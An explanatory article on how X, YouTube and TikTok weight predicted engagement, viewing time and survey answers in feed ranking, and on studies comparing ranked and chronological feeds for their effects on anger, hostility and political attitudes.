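People on X divided 234 by 0.5 and began to claim that a single report cancels out 468 likes. X's engineers have since added a long comment to the code explaining the mistake. The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it.

Suppose a post has 10,000 likes and 30 reports. If the weights multiplied these counts, its score would be 0.5 × 10,000 − 234 × 30 = −2,020, and it would sink in everyone's feed. Under the formula X actually uses, the score depends on who is looking. Here are two possible viewers, counting only likes and reports:

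| Viewer | Chance of a like | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan of the author | 5% | 0.001% | 0.025 − 0.002 = 0.023 |
| Opponent | 1% | 0.1% | 0.005 − 0.234 = −0.229 |

The post and its 30 reports are the same in both rows. The fan may well see it near the top. The opponent's score is negative unless other predicted actions make up the difference. X compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so the post would then rank below every post whose original score was positive.

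In this formula, the like and report terms cancel when a viewer is 468 times as likely to like a post as to report it. For a viewer with a 10% chance of liking the post, this happens when the chance of reporting it is about 1 in 4,700. The weight on reports is so large because people rarely report posts.

Past likes and reports can still affect the score indirectly, because the model uses them to make its predictions. Messing wrote that in the 2023 system, data on the first responses to a tweet soon dominated everything else. A campaign of mass reporting might also influence moderation or the data on which X trains its models. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula doesn't rule out either effect.

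In principle, reports could reduce ragebait more than a lower reply weight would. If the provocation in the example had a 0.05% chance of drawing a report from this viewer, its score would fall by 0.117 points, slightly more than the 0.115 it had. But the model would have to predict an event that happens once in 2,000 views, and a small error would move the post between the top and bottom of the feed. Facebook had the same difficulty with negative feedback.

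### Labels for reply bait

X kept adjusting the formula after August. Mick, who reads each release of the code with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that in late 2026 a like was worth 0.708 points and a reply to a mutual's original post was still worth 20. Such a reply was worth about 28 likes, close to what *any* reply was worth in 2023. He also reports that the penalty for "not interested" had grown in several steps from 43.2 points to 55.72.

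He also found a more direct remedy for posts that try to attract replies. On 19 November X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. A Grok-based spam check assigns these labels. According to X's description of the reply label, "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." With that label, the provocation in the example would keep only its points for likes, 0.03 × 0.708 = 0.021.

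Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was in force, because the last switch that controls it isn't in the public code. He thinks it probably was, since X had begun looking up the labels for the top 200 candidate posts each time it built a feed.

The labels address a problem that the mutual bonus does not, because they can take points away from a stranger's post. But they may not catch the right posts. Two of Yu and colleagues' examples, the requests for a story about a frog and for help choosing a profile picture, openly ask for replies but are unlikely to start a fight. An insulting post that never asks for a response might go unlabeled and still draw many angry replies.

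X had also built, but not switched on, a rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they got more than seven reposts per 100 likes. X calls this signal "negativity". The frog tweet had 22 retweets per 100 likes, so the rule would have treated it as negative. The question about school shootings had 36 per 100, and the family photo from Italy had fewer than one. Those tweets date from 2018 and people may repost differently now, but a high ratio of reposts to likes seems a poor way to tell hostile posts from popular games.

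### Reading time

In October 2026, Musk announced two models that predict what users will read instead of what they will respond to. One helps rank posts by estimating how long a user will spend looking at them. The other finds candidate posts that the user is likely to read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X hasn't said whether all users have the new models or how much weight they carry compared with likes and replies. Musk also posted a chart of rising "user active seconds", but nobody outside the company has verified it, and it doesn't show that these models caused the rise.

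The August code already gave viewing time a weight of 0.004 per predicted second. Although it takes 125 seconds to equal one certain like, this weight can still matter, because nearly every post gets a few seconds of attention and no post is certain to get a like. Ten seconds add 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like or a 0.8% chance of a reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the real contribution depends on how X scales the predictions, so these figures are only a rough guide.

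If it is roughly right, reading time could undo the bonus for friends even when the viewer writes nothing. Suppose the viewer spends 5 seconds on the mutual's photo and 30 on the provocation, which has a long quarrel underneath. The photo rises from 0.150 to 0.170 and the provocation from 0.115 to 0.235, so the provocation is back on top. Even with the discount for strangers, it scores 0.176 and stays narrowly ahead.

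Ranking posts by whether someone is likely to finish them might favour quarrels less than ranking them by viewing time, since a short friendly post is easy to finish. In 2023, Narayanan was glad to find no sign that Twitter was predicting how long people would pause over a tweet. He thought ranking by such signals would promote trashy posts that people can't help staring at, even if they would never like or retweet them.

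## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has ranked videos by viewing time since 2012, more than a decade before X announced its reading-time models. Viewing time is a passive signal because people produce it just by continuing to watch. It doesn't record approval, as a like does, or argument, as a comment can, so someone who watches a quarrel in disgust adds as many minutes as someone who enjoys it. YouTube's staff have publicly explained why they stopped ranking mainly by clicks and, later, why viewing time wasn't enough either.

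### Clicks and misleading thumbnails

YouTube's early recommendations were a single page of popular videos, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. By early 2011, when the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations, his team was using machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply.

The team then noticed that people were hopping quickly from video to video, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail (the still image that advertises a video) of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and go back to try another video. Each failed attempt added a view, so bad recommendations could make the figures look better.

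In a 2012 post, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

### The switch in March 2012

On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in which videos it suggested. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Later that year, YouTube also began ranking search results by watch time.

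YouTube said its new objective favoured videos that increased a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on whatever they watched next. A two-minute video that led to another half-hour of viewing could therefore rank above a ten-minute video after which people left.

Some creators had already started making shorter videos, so that viewers would finish a larger share of each one, while others made longer videos to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this might not work. But one play of a one-minute video can add at most a minute of watch time, so a system that predicts watch time will tend to favour longer videos unless engineers correct for length. Some researchers do this by comparing each view only with views of videos of similar length.

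Makers of misleading videos lost income. Goodrow recalled one who complained that he had quit his job to make them and would now have to go back to work.

Whether people watched more in total during the first months is less clear. With a fifth fewer views, the average view had to become 25% longer to keep the total constant. Business Insider, citing Adweek, reports that the average view rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports a rise from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95, or only 17%. Combined with a 20% fall in views, that would mean about 7% less viewing. Softpedia also reported that total time on the site was down, but YouTube said viewing time had increased immediately. The figures may cover different months or define a view differently.

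Goodrow says that just as many people visited the site as before. Cunningham and colleagues cite him for a long-term rise in retention, though the post they cite mentions only the fall in views. By 2015, YouTube was reporting that watch time had grown 50% a year since the change. Online video was growing anyway, so without a comparison group, the increase can't all be credited to the new objective.

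YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. It also noted that more viewing gave its partners more chances to earn revenue, so the company had a commercial reason to accept this view.

### How the 2016 model turned clicks into minutes

To rank by watch time, a system has to predict how long someone will watch a video they haven't yet clicked on. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the neural network that ranked YouTube's candidate videos. It learned from impressions (times when YouTube showed someone a thumbnail) and whether each one led to a click.

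The usual method for such yes-or-no data is logistic regression, which estimates the odds of a click, or the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions without one. YouTube's engineers kept this method but counted each impression with a click once for every second (or minute) watched. Each impression without a click counted once.

Here is how that works for three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

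| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Actual minutes per impression | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading fight clip | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.050 | 50 / 900 = 0.056 |
| Celebrity feud | 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.500 | 500 / 950 = 0.526 |
| Cooking tutorial | 30 | 8 | 240 | 0.240 | 240 / 970 = 0.247 |

Without the weights, the fight clip has the best odds of being clicked, 100 to 900. With them, its 100 clicks count as only 50, because viewers watched it for a total of 50 minutes, and it drops to last place.

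*Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* derives the general result. If a video has N impressions, k clicks and T minutes of viewing in total, and P = k / N is the share of impressions that led to a click, then:

learned odds = T / (N − k) = (T / N) × 1 / (1 − P)

The first factor, T / N, is the expected viewing time per impression, which is what YouTube wanted. The second is close to 1 when clicks are rare. In the table it makes the estimates 11%, 5% and 3% too high, which doesn't change the order. To rank new candidates, the system takes the exponential of the model's raw output to get the odds, then sorts by them.

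The shortcut would fail in an app where videos start automatically. If 80% of impressions led to a view, the estimate would be five times too high.

The celebrity feud video now ranks first. The model would give it the same score whether its viewers loved it or merely found it hard to stop watching.

### Likes and ratings in the 2019 system

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a later system that predicted several kinds of behaviour at once. Some of its objectives measured engagement, such as clicks and how much people watched, and others measured satisfaction, such as likes and users' ratings of recommendations. The system used likes as a check on whether a video had been worth watching, whereas Facebook's 2018 formula treated them as the weakest form of engagement.

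The features that predict a click may not predict a like, so training one network to predict both can make it worse at each. YouTube's network therefore contained several smaller networks called experts. For each objective, a component called a gate learned how much to draw on each expert. KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019) explains that people still tuned the weights that combined the predictions into one score. Those weights determined how much a predicted like counted relative to predicted watch time.

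Zhao and colleagues also had to correct for position, because people often click on a video just because it is at the top of the list. Suppose two videos are equally appealing, but the one in first place gets clicks from 10% of viewers and the one in fifth place gets clicks from 5%. A model that ignores position would rate the first video twice as appealing, keep it on top, and then train on the extra clicks it got there.

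To break this loop, the researchers added a small side network that estimated the effect of a video's position. The estimate also depended on the viewer's device, since phones and computers show different numbers of videos. During training, the system added this estimate to the main network's prediction, so the main network didn't have to account for clicks due to position. When ranking new videos, the system could leave the position effect out.

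### Play time beside likes and comments on TikTok

TikTok, by contrast, has described viewing time as one term in a weighted sum. In December 2021, The New York Times reported a simplified scoring formula from an internal TikTok document:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is a weight. The report didn't give the weights, so the formula doesn't show whether viewing time matters more than comments.

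Viewing time is especially informative on TikTok because videos play automatically, one after another, and users like or comment on few of them. For the other videos, the main evidence of what users thought is how long they watched before swiping away.

A weight on play time can promote a quarrel that holds people's attention, as a weight on reading time can on X. Unlike a weight on comments, it would equally promote a soothing video that people watched for as long but nobody wanted to discuss.

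### "Valued watchtime"

YouTube eventually decided that some viewing time was worth little to the viewer. Fortune (2019) reported that the company says it changed its system in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. Fortune also reported on a new internal metric called "quality watch time". YouTube declined to comment on that metric and didn't say whether it had abandoned ordinary watch time.

In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, which YouTube published in 2021, Goodrow admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. To distinguish such viewing from time well spent, YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

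In the invented example, suppose viewers who would give four or five stars account for 20% of the minutes spent on the celebrity feud and 75% of those spent on the cooking tutorial. For every 1,000 impressions, the feud then gets 100 valued minutes and the tutorial 180, so the tutorial ranks first. YouTube hasn't published how it combines ratings with viewing time, so its real calculation may differ.

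Most people never see or answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how they would have answered. Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this uses the same technology as predicting clicks. Unlike a click, a survey answer can show what the person thought of the video after watching it.

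A creator once asked Goodrow whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. According to Tubefilter (2021), he replied that it depended on which the viewer was more likely to find satisfying. He ranked satisfaction second, after "responsibility", YouTube's term for limiting harmful and misleading videos.

### What surveys miss

One advantage of surveys over likes is that the company chooses at random whom to ask, whereas likes come disproportionately from the people who use the button most. But response rates can be low, and the people who answer may have different tastes from those who don't. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a one-question survey shown below a video, "Are you satisfied with this video?" Fewer than 2% of the people who saw the survey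 clicked on it.

YouTube holds back some survey answers from training and compares them with the model's predictions. That is a sensible test, but it measures only how well the model predicts the answers of people who respond to surveys.

The predictions can be weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of around 0.2 with the actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. Such a model can still improve a feed slightly over millions of recommendations, but it will often be wrong about a particular person and video. Accuracy also varies by subject, so a model that works for cat videos may do worse on politics.

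The answer options in a survey also matter. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything below four on a five-point scale. If nearly every rating is a four or five, valued watch time is almost the same as ordinary watch time. This may be why one YouTube survey offered options ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", only one of them negative.

Even when viewers answer surveys honestly and accurately, their answers don't show whether a video is true. Goodrow gave the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube doesn't want to recommend these, so it uses other models, trained on the judgements of human evaluators, to demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules.

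Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention. But Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by predicted survey answers makes people more likely to come back.

### Satisfaction over a longer period

YouTube has since changed how it combines its predictions. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small model that replaced the earlier formula, first beside the video being watched and later on the homepage and in Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. It assumes that people go down a list and, at each video, either click, skip to the next one or leave. The best order then comes from sorting the videos by:

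P(click) / (P(click) + P(leave)) × lift

Lift is the extra satisfaction YouTube expects a viewer to get, during the current visit and future ones, from watching this video instead of leaving the list.

A high click rate matters much less here than under the old objectives, because someone who skips a video just looks at the next one. A video with a 1% chance of a click and a 0.1% chance of driving the viewer away scores 0.91 on the first factor. A video with a 10% chance of a click and a 5% chance of driving the viewer away scores 0.67. If the second video also disappoints people who click, its lift will be low as well.

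In live tests lasting weeks, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, and adding the chance that people would leave the list raised it by a further 0.66%. In another test, the engineers ignored the value of what people might do elsewhere on YouTube after leaving a list. Satisfaction credited to that page's recommendations rose by 0.2%, but the overall measure fell by 0.46%, so a team judged only on its own page would have launched the worse version.

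YouTube defined the measure used to report these gains, so they aren't independent evidence that viewers were happier. People still choose which objective comes first and how far the others may fall, although software now adjusts the weights to stay within those limits.

YouTube still takes viewing time into account. In September 2025, its *Impressions & click-through-rate FAQs* told creators that clickbait gets fewer recommendations because people tend to stop watching it early. In a September 2026 interview on one of the company's own channels, Todd Beaupré, who oversees growth and discovery at YouTube, said, "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value," according to PPC Land. He described a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes, and said surveys help distinguish time spent from satisfaction.

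Beaupré said the weights differ between people and for the same person at different times. Viewing time may count for more on a television, and likes or dislikes for more on a phone, where they are easier to give. YouTube offered no figures to support this. In June 2026, it replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart, losing one direct signal that a video had wasted someone's time.

### Did watch time lead people to extreme videos?

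Critics feared that extreme videos hold attention, and that a system built to increase watch time would lead people towards them step by step. In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that after she watched recordings of Donald Trump's rallies, YouTube began to recommend and play white supremacist videos. The Mozilla Foundation has listed similar "rabbit hole" claims and argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

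Pew Research Center (2018) used software that started from videos on popular English-language channels and followed four recommendations in a row, choosing each at random. Across 174,117 such sequences, the videos became progressively longer and more popular as the software moved from one recommendation to the next. A system that rewards viewing time would be expected to produce this pattern, but long, popular videos are not necessarily extreme.

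Beaupré rejects the idea that YouTube pushes long videos. "Puddles don't cause rain," he said, arguing that people watching on televisions want longer videos and the system responds. Pew's software had no such preference, and YouTube still recommended longer videos to it. But the system had presumably learnt from earlier viewers, so the result doesn't show whether the viewers' preference or the recommendations came first.

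Goodrow says there is no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. YouTube was already demoting flat-earth videos when he wrote this, which makes the comparison weak.

Goodrow's evidence on tabloid-style videos is better. When YouTube demoted them, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. His own post reports only the later gain, which was also 0.5%. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it, so a team guided by watch time alone might well have dropped this one.

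Outside researchers have found it hard to separate the recommender's influence from what viewers wanted anyway because, as Brookings explains, a person's watch history combines the two. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) partly addressed this by comparing more than 300,000 Americans' activity on YouTube with their activity elsewhere online from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience. The researchers found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused such viewing, which seemed to reflect interests that people also pursued on other sites. Their data recorded what people opened but not every recommendation they saw.

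Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) also recorded recommendations, using browser data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. About 80% of the time spent on extremist channels came from 0.6% of participants. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

Brookings describes a study from autumn 2020 in which 527 users, logged in to their own accounts, started from an assigned video and repeatedly clicked on recommendations selected by a fixed rule instead of choosing for themselves. The recommendations didn't lead the vast majority of users to extreme content, but they became slightly narrower in ideology and moved slightly to the right.

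Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts instead of people, training them on videos of different political leanings. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme as the accounts kept watching, but a growing share, especially for accounts on the far right, came from channels the researchers classed as problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. That share never exceeded 2.5%, though about 36% of the accounts encountered such videos.

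A later study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), comes closest to measuring cause and effect. Pairs of bots first watched the same videos as a real user. One bot then continued with the user's actual choices, while the other followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the users' own choices did, especially for the heaviest partisan viewers.

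Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that the results of such audits depend heavily on their design. A bot that follows every recommendation behaves differently from a lonely person who follows only the alarming ones, and an average can hide a few people whom the system did lead towards extremism. Still, studies with quite different designs found that recommendations weren't sending most viewers in that direction.

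Apart from the 2021 study, these audits mainly cover YouTube after it had added surveys to its ranking and, in January 2019, begun demoting borderline videos. So they can't be used to clear a system that optimised mainly for watch time. YouTube says the 2019 changes led to a 70% drop in US viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to. If that is right, much of this viewing had depended on YouTube recommending the videos, even if the people who clicked on them were already interested.

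## X's ranked feed compared with a chronological one

Unlike YouTube, Twitter let users switch between a ranked feed and a reverse-chronological one. In 2023, two research teams working without the company's help used this option to measure the overall effect of ranking. One asked people to rate tweets from both feeds. The other paid people to stay on one feed for seven weeks and then asked about their political opinions.

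Switching feeds changes every weight at once, so neither experiment separates the effect of likes from that of replies. The results are about engagement ranking as Twitter ran it in the year when its published formula gave a reply the same weight as 27 likes.

### Tweets rated by the people who would have seen them

Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and hid them from the person. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the person's chronological feed. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. Some took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

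For every tweet, participants said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged which way the tweet leaned, whether the author was attacking the opposing side, and whether it made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right.

Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (measured against the typical spread between participants' averages in the chronological feed). They were also more partisan and more often hostile to the other side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed some anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 44% attacked the other side, compared with 37%. Both feeds contained about the same number of political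 tweets, so the ranking mainly changed which political tweets people saw.

Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (−0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08). These effects are small on the survey's scale, which ran from −2 for "much worse" to +2 for "much better". The average rating of opponents was about 0.04 points lower, counting every non-political tweet as making no difference. In the ranked feed, 38% of political tweets made people feel worse about the other side, compared with 34% in the chronological feed.

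Participants felt happier reading the ranked tweets (+0.12), but also angrier (+0.27), more anxious (+0.12) and sadder (+0.09). The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings partly on whether users come back.

Overall, people slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets (+0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). Milli and colleagues give the answers behind these averages:

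| Did participants want tweets like this? | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 63% | 65% |
| All tweets: no | 13% | 13% |
| Political tweets: yes | 60% | 56% |
| Political tweets: no | 16% | 22% |

Hostility may explain the answers on political tweets, but some participants may have rejected tweets because they disagreed with them, not because the tweets were angry. The ranked feed showed many participants more tweets from their political opponents. Among left-leaning participants, who made up 77% of the sample, right-leaning tweets rose from 8% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one. Among right-leaning participants, the share from the left was 21% in both feeds.

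Participants' politics could also have affected how they judged an author's tone, so the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets too. Its labels also showed more anger, partisanship and hostility in the ranked feed.

### What else differed between the feeds

A chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly, so it isn't neutral. Tweets from the news agency Reuters filled 532 places in participants' chronological lists but only 14 in their ranked ones. Elon Musk's tweets filled 151 places in the chronological lists and 1,387 in the ranked ones, or about 8% of all the ranked places. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. If the allegation was right, part of the difference between the feeds came from a deliberate boost rather than from predicted engagement.

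Research in France suggests that the results don't depend on Musk's tweets or on the posts the ranked feed adds from accounts people don't follow. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a browser extension to record what 463 volunteers saw, and compared it with everything that many of the accounts they followed had posted. Twitter showed toxic and emotional tweets more often than their share of the posts would predict, and neutral tweets less often. It also favoured accounts that posted less often, and those that posted more than ten times a day got about 22% less exposure than their share of the posts would predict.

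The volunteers chose to join after hearing about the project, and they used Twitter on computers, not phones. Bouchaud and colleagues don't claim that their findings hold for all users. But they used a different method from the American study, in a different country at nearly the same time, and got similar results, which makes it more likely that the ranking favoured emotional tweets.

The two studies' findings on political opponents seem to conflict. French volunteers on the left and centre-left saw fewer tweets from the right-leaning accounts they followed than those accounts' share of the posts would predict. The difference may come from tweets by strangers, meaning accounts the volunteers didn't follow. Far-right tweets were 3.7 times as common among the strangers' tweets these volunteers saw as among tweets from the accounts they followed. A ranked feed can therefore show people more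 posts from accounts they follow and agree with, and also more from strangers they disagree with.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues later built a third feed from participants' answers about whether they wanted each tweet. They scored the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a second version, they broke ties in favour of tweets that didn't attack the other side.

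This table shows how each ranking differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Twitter's ranking | Stated preference, random ties | Stated preference, ties against hostility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Anger felt by readers | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Happiness felt by readers | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
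| Hostility to the other side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Readers' feelings about opponents | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Wanting the political tweets | −0.18 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most of the extra anger, partisanship and hostility. The big gains in the last row are automatic, because the researchers used the same answers to choose the tweets and to score the result.

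Showing people the tweets they ask for might put them in an echo chamber, where they see less anger mainly because the people who disagree with them are missing. When ties in the ranking were broken at random, partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from the reader's opponents dropped out. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly from those under Twitter's ranking.

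Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets avoided this problem. It cut hostility below the chronological level without showing people more tweets from their own side, and they wanted the tweets just as much. Tie-breaking had such a large effect because participants said they wanted nearly two-thirds of the tweets, which left about thirteen of the twenty competing for ten places. A platform with thousands of candidate posts would have even more room to choose the less hostile of two wanted posts, although it would have to predict which posts people would say they want.

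These rankings were exploratory, because the researchers hadn't committed to them in advance. The pool had only twenty posts, and Twitter's own ranking had picked half of them. It may have had too few polite posts from opponents to show whether people are glad to read them. Nobody used these feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have come back to them.

### Seven weeks on a different feed

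The feelings people have about political opponents right after reading a tweet may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) looked for lasting effects in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In July 2023 they recruited active X users in the United States through the polling firm YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% said they used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

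Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed before the study and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure what happens when people turn ranking on and, separately, what happens when they turn it off:

| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Stayed ranked | Turned ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
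| Share of policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning ranking on moved people towards conservative positions on all three political questions. On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The shift seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views hardly changing, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

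Turning ranking off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. This isn't simply due to a small sample, since three times as many people took part in this half of the experiment. The estimate on the combined index was 0.017, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so the data rule out a reversal anywhere near as large as 0.12.

Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarization (the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own side and towards the other). In the earlier study, people felt slightly worse about opponents just after reading a tweet. Both findings can be true, because such feelings may fade or be too small to show up when someone rates a whole party weeks later.

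### Why turning ranking off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. In the first 100 posts of each feed, 17.1% were conservative in the ranked feed and 14.6% in the chronological one. Liberal posts were still about twice as common, at 33.0% and 32.0% respectively. Political activists supplied 27.3% of ranked posts and 21.5% of chronological ones, while news organisations supplied 11.3% of ranked posts and 26.7% of chronological ones.

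People who turned ranking on discovered and followed some of these accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Turning ranking off later would not undo those follows, so the accounts' posts would keep appearing. The same would apply to long-time users of the ranked feed, who would already have followed such accounts.

The researchers tested part of this explanation by comparing the chronological feeds available to participants at the end of the study. These feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts among people who had turned ranking on than among people who had kept the chronological setting. There had been no such difference at the start, so a few weeks of ranking had also changed what appeared in the chronological feed.

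This evidence doesn't show that following the accounts changed anyone's opinions, because someone whose views had already shifted might then follow conservative activists. Only 2,387 people allowed the researchers to see which accounts they followed, and 599 ran the extension that recorded their feeds at the end.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from people who keep the default. In this sample, they were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. The contrast between turning ranking on and turning it off remained after adjusting for those differences, but the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain some of it.

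Another difficulty is that the ranked feed was X's default, so many of the chronological users had probably tried it before. If the accounts people find there have such lasting effects, these users should already have shown some of them, and the experiment may understate the effect of using the ranked feed for the first time. Alternatively, the ranked feed may have recommended different accounts in 2023 than it did when these people last used it.

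### Why the shift was towards conservative views

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks users' shift towards more conservative positions was a by-product of ranking by engagement. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), he says that the system promotes highly engaging political posts and that these happened to be more conservative in this setting. Because an engagement formula has no term for conservatism, the same formula might promote left-wing posts in another country or year.

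Research on Twitter found that the ranked feed already favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the company. But this doesn't rule out other causes in 2023, when Musk's own tweets were unusually prominent. Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend partly on the preferences of a platform's owner. Their experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from predicted engagement, because participants could only accept or reject X's whole system.

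### Likes and comments in the two feeds

Gauthier and colleagues did record how many likes and comments each post had. If the heavy weight on replies had pushed the feed strongly towards posts that attract arguments, one might expect the ranked posts to have many more comments per like. They didn't:

| Per post | Chronological | Ranked | Ranked ÷ chronological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likes | 2,781 | 13,212 | 4.8 |
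| Average comments | 145 | 722 | 5.0 |
| Median likes | 40 | 933 | 23 |
| Median comments | 3 | 56 | 19 |

The average comment and like counts give 5.2 comments per 100 likes in the chronological feed and 5.5 in the ranked one. The medians, which a few viral posts can't distort, suggest a slightly lower ratio in the ranked feed. The ranked feed mostly showed posts that were more popular by every measure.

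This doesn't show that the weight on replies was harmless, because X scores posts separately for each viewer. A post with an ordinary number of comments overall could still rank first for the person most likely to argue with it. The same average could also result from a mixture of more quarrels and more celebrity photos with huge numbers of likes. Entertainment accounts supplied 51.6% of posts in the ranked feed, compared with 42.4% in the chronological one.

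Milli and colleagues report how many likes and retweets the tweets in each feed had, but not how many replies, so their study can't settle the question either.

### The Facebook and Instagram experiment of 2020

Before the experiment on X, the best evidence about political attitudes came from Meta's platforms. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. Andrew Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. The researchers measured affective polarization between two weeks and three months after the start.

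*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a similar result from another experiment during the same election. Cutting posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users exposed them to more sources from the other side and less uvcivil language, but did not change any of eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims.

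The experiment on X suggests that these results support a narrower conclusion than the one many people drew, which was that feed ranking has little influence on political opinions. Meta's chronological-feed study only tested turning ranking off, for people who had mostly been using it for years, and turning it off had no effect on X either. It is still unknown whether turning ranking on would have shifted opinions on Facebook, whose ranking in 2020 may have favoured different content from X's in 2023.

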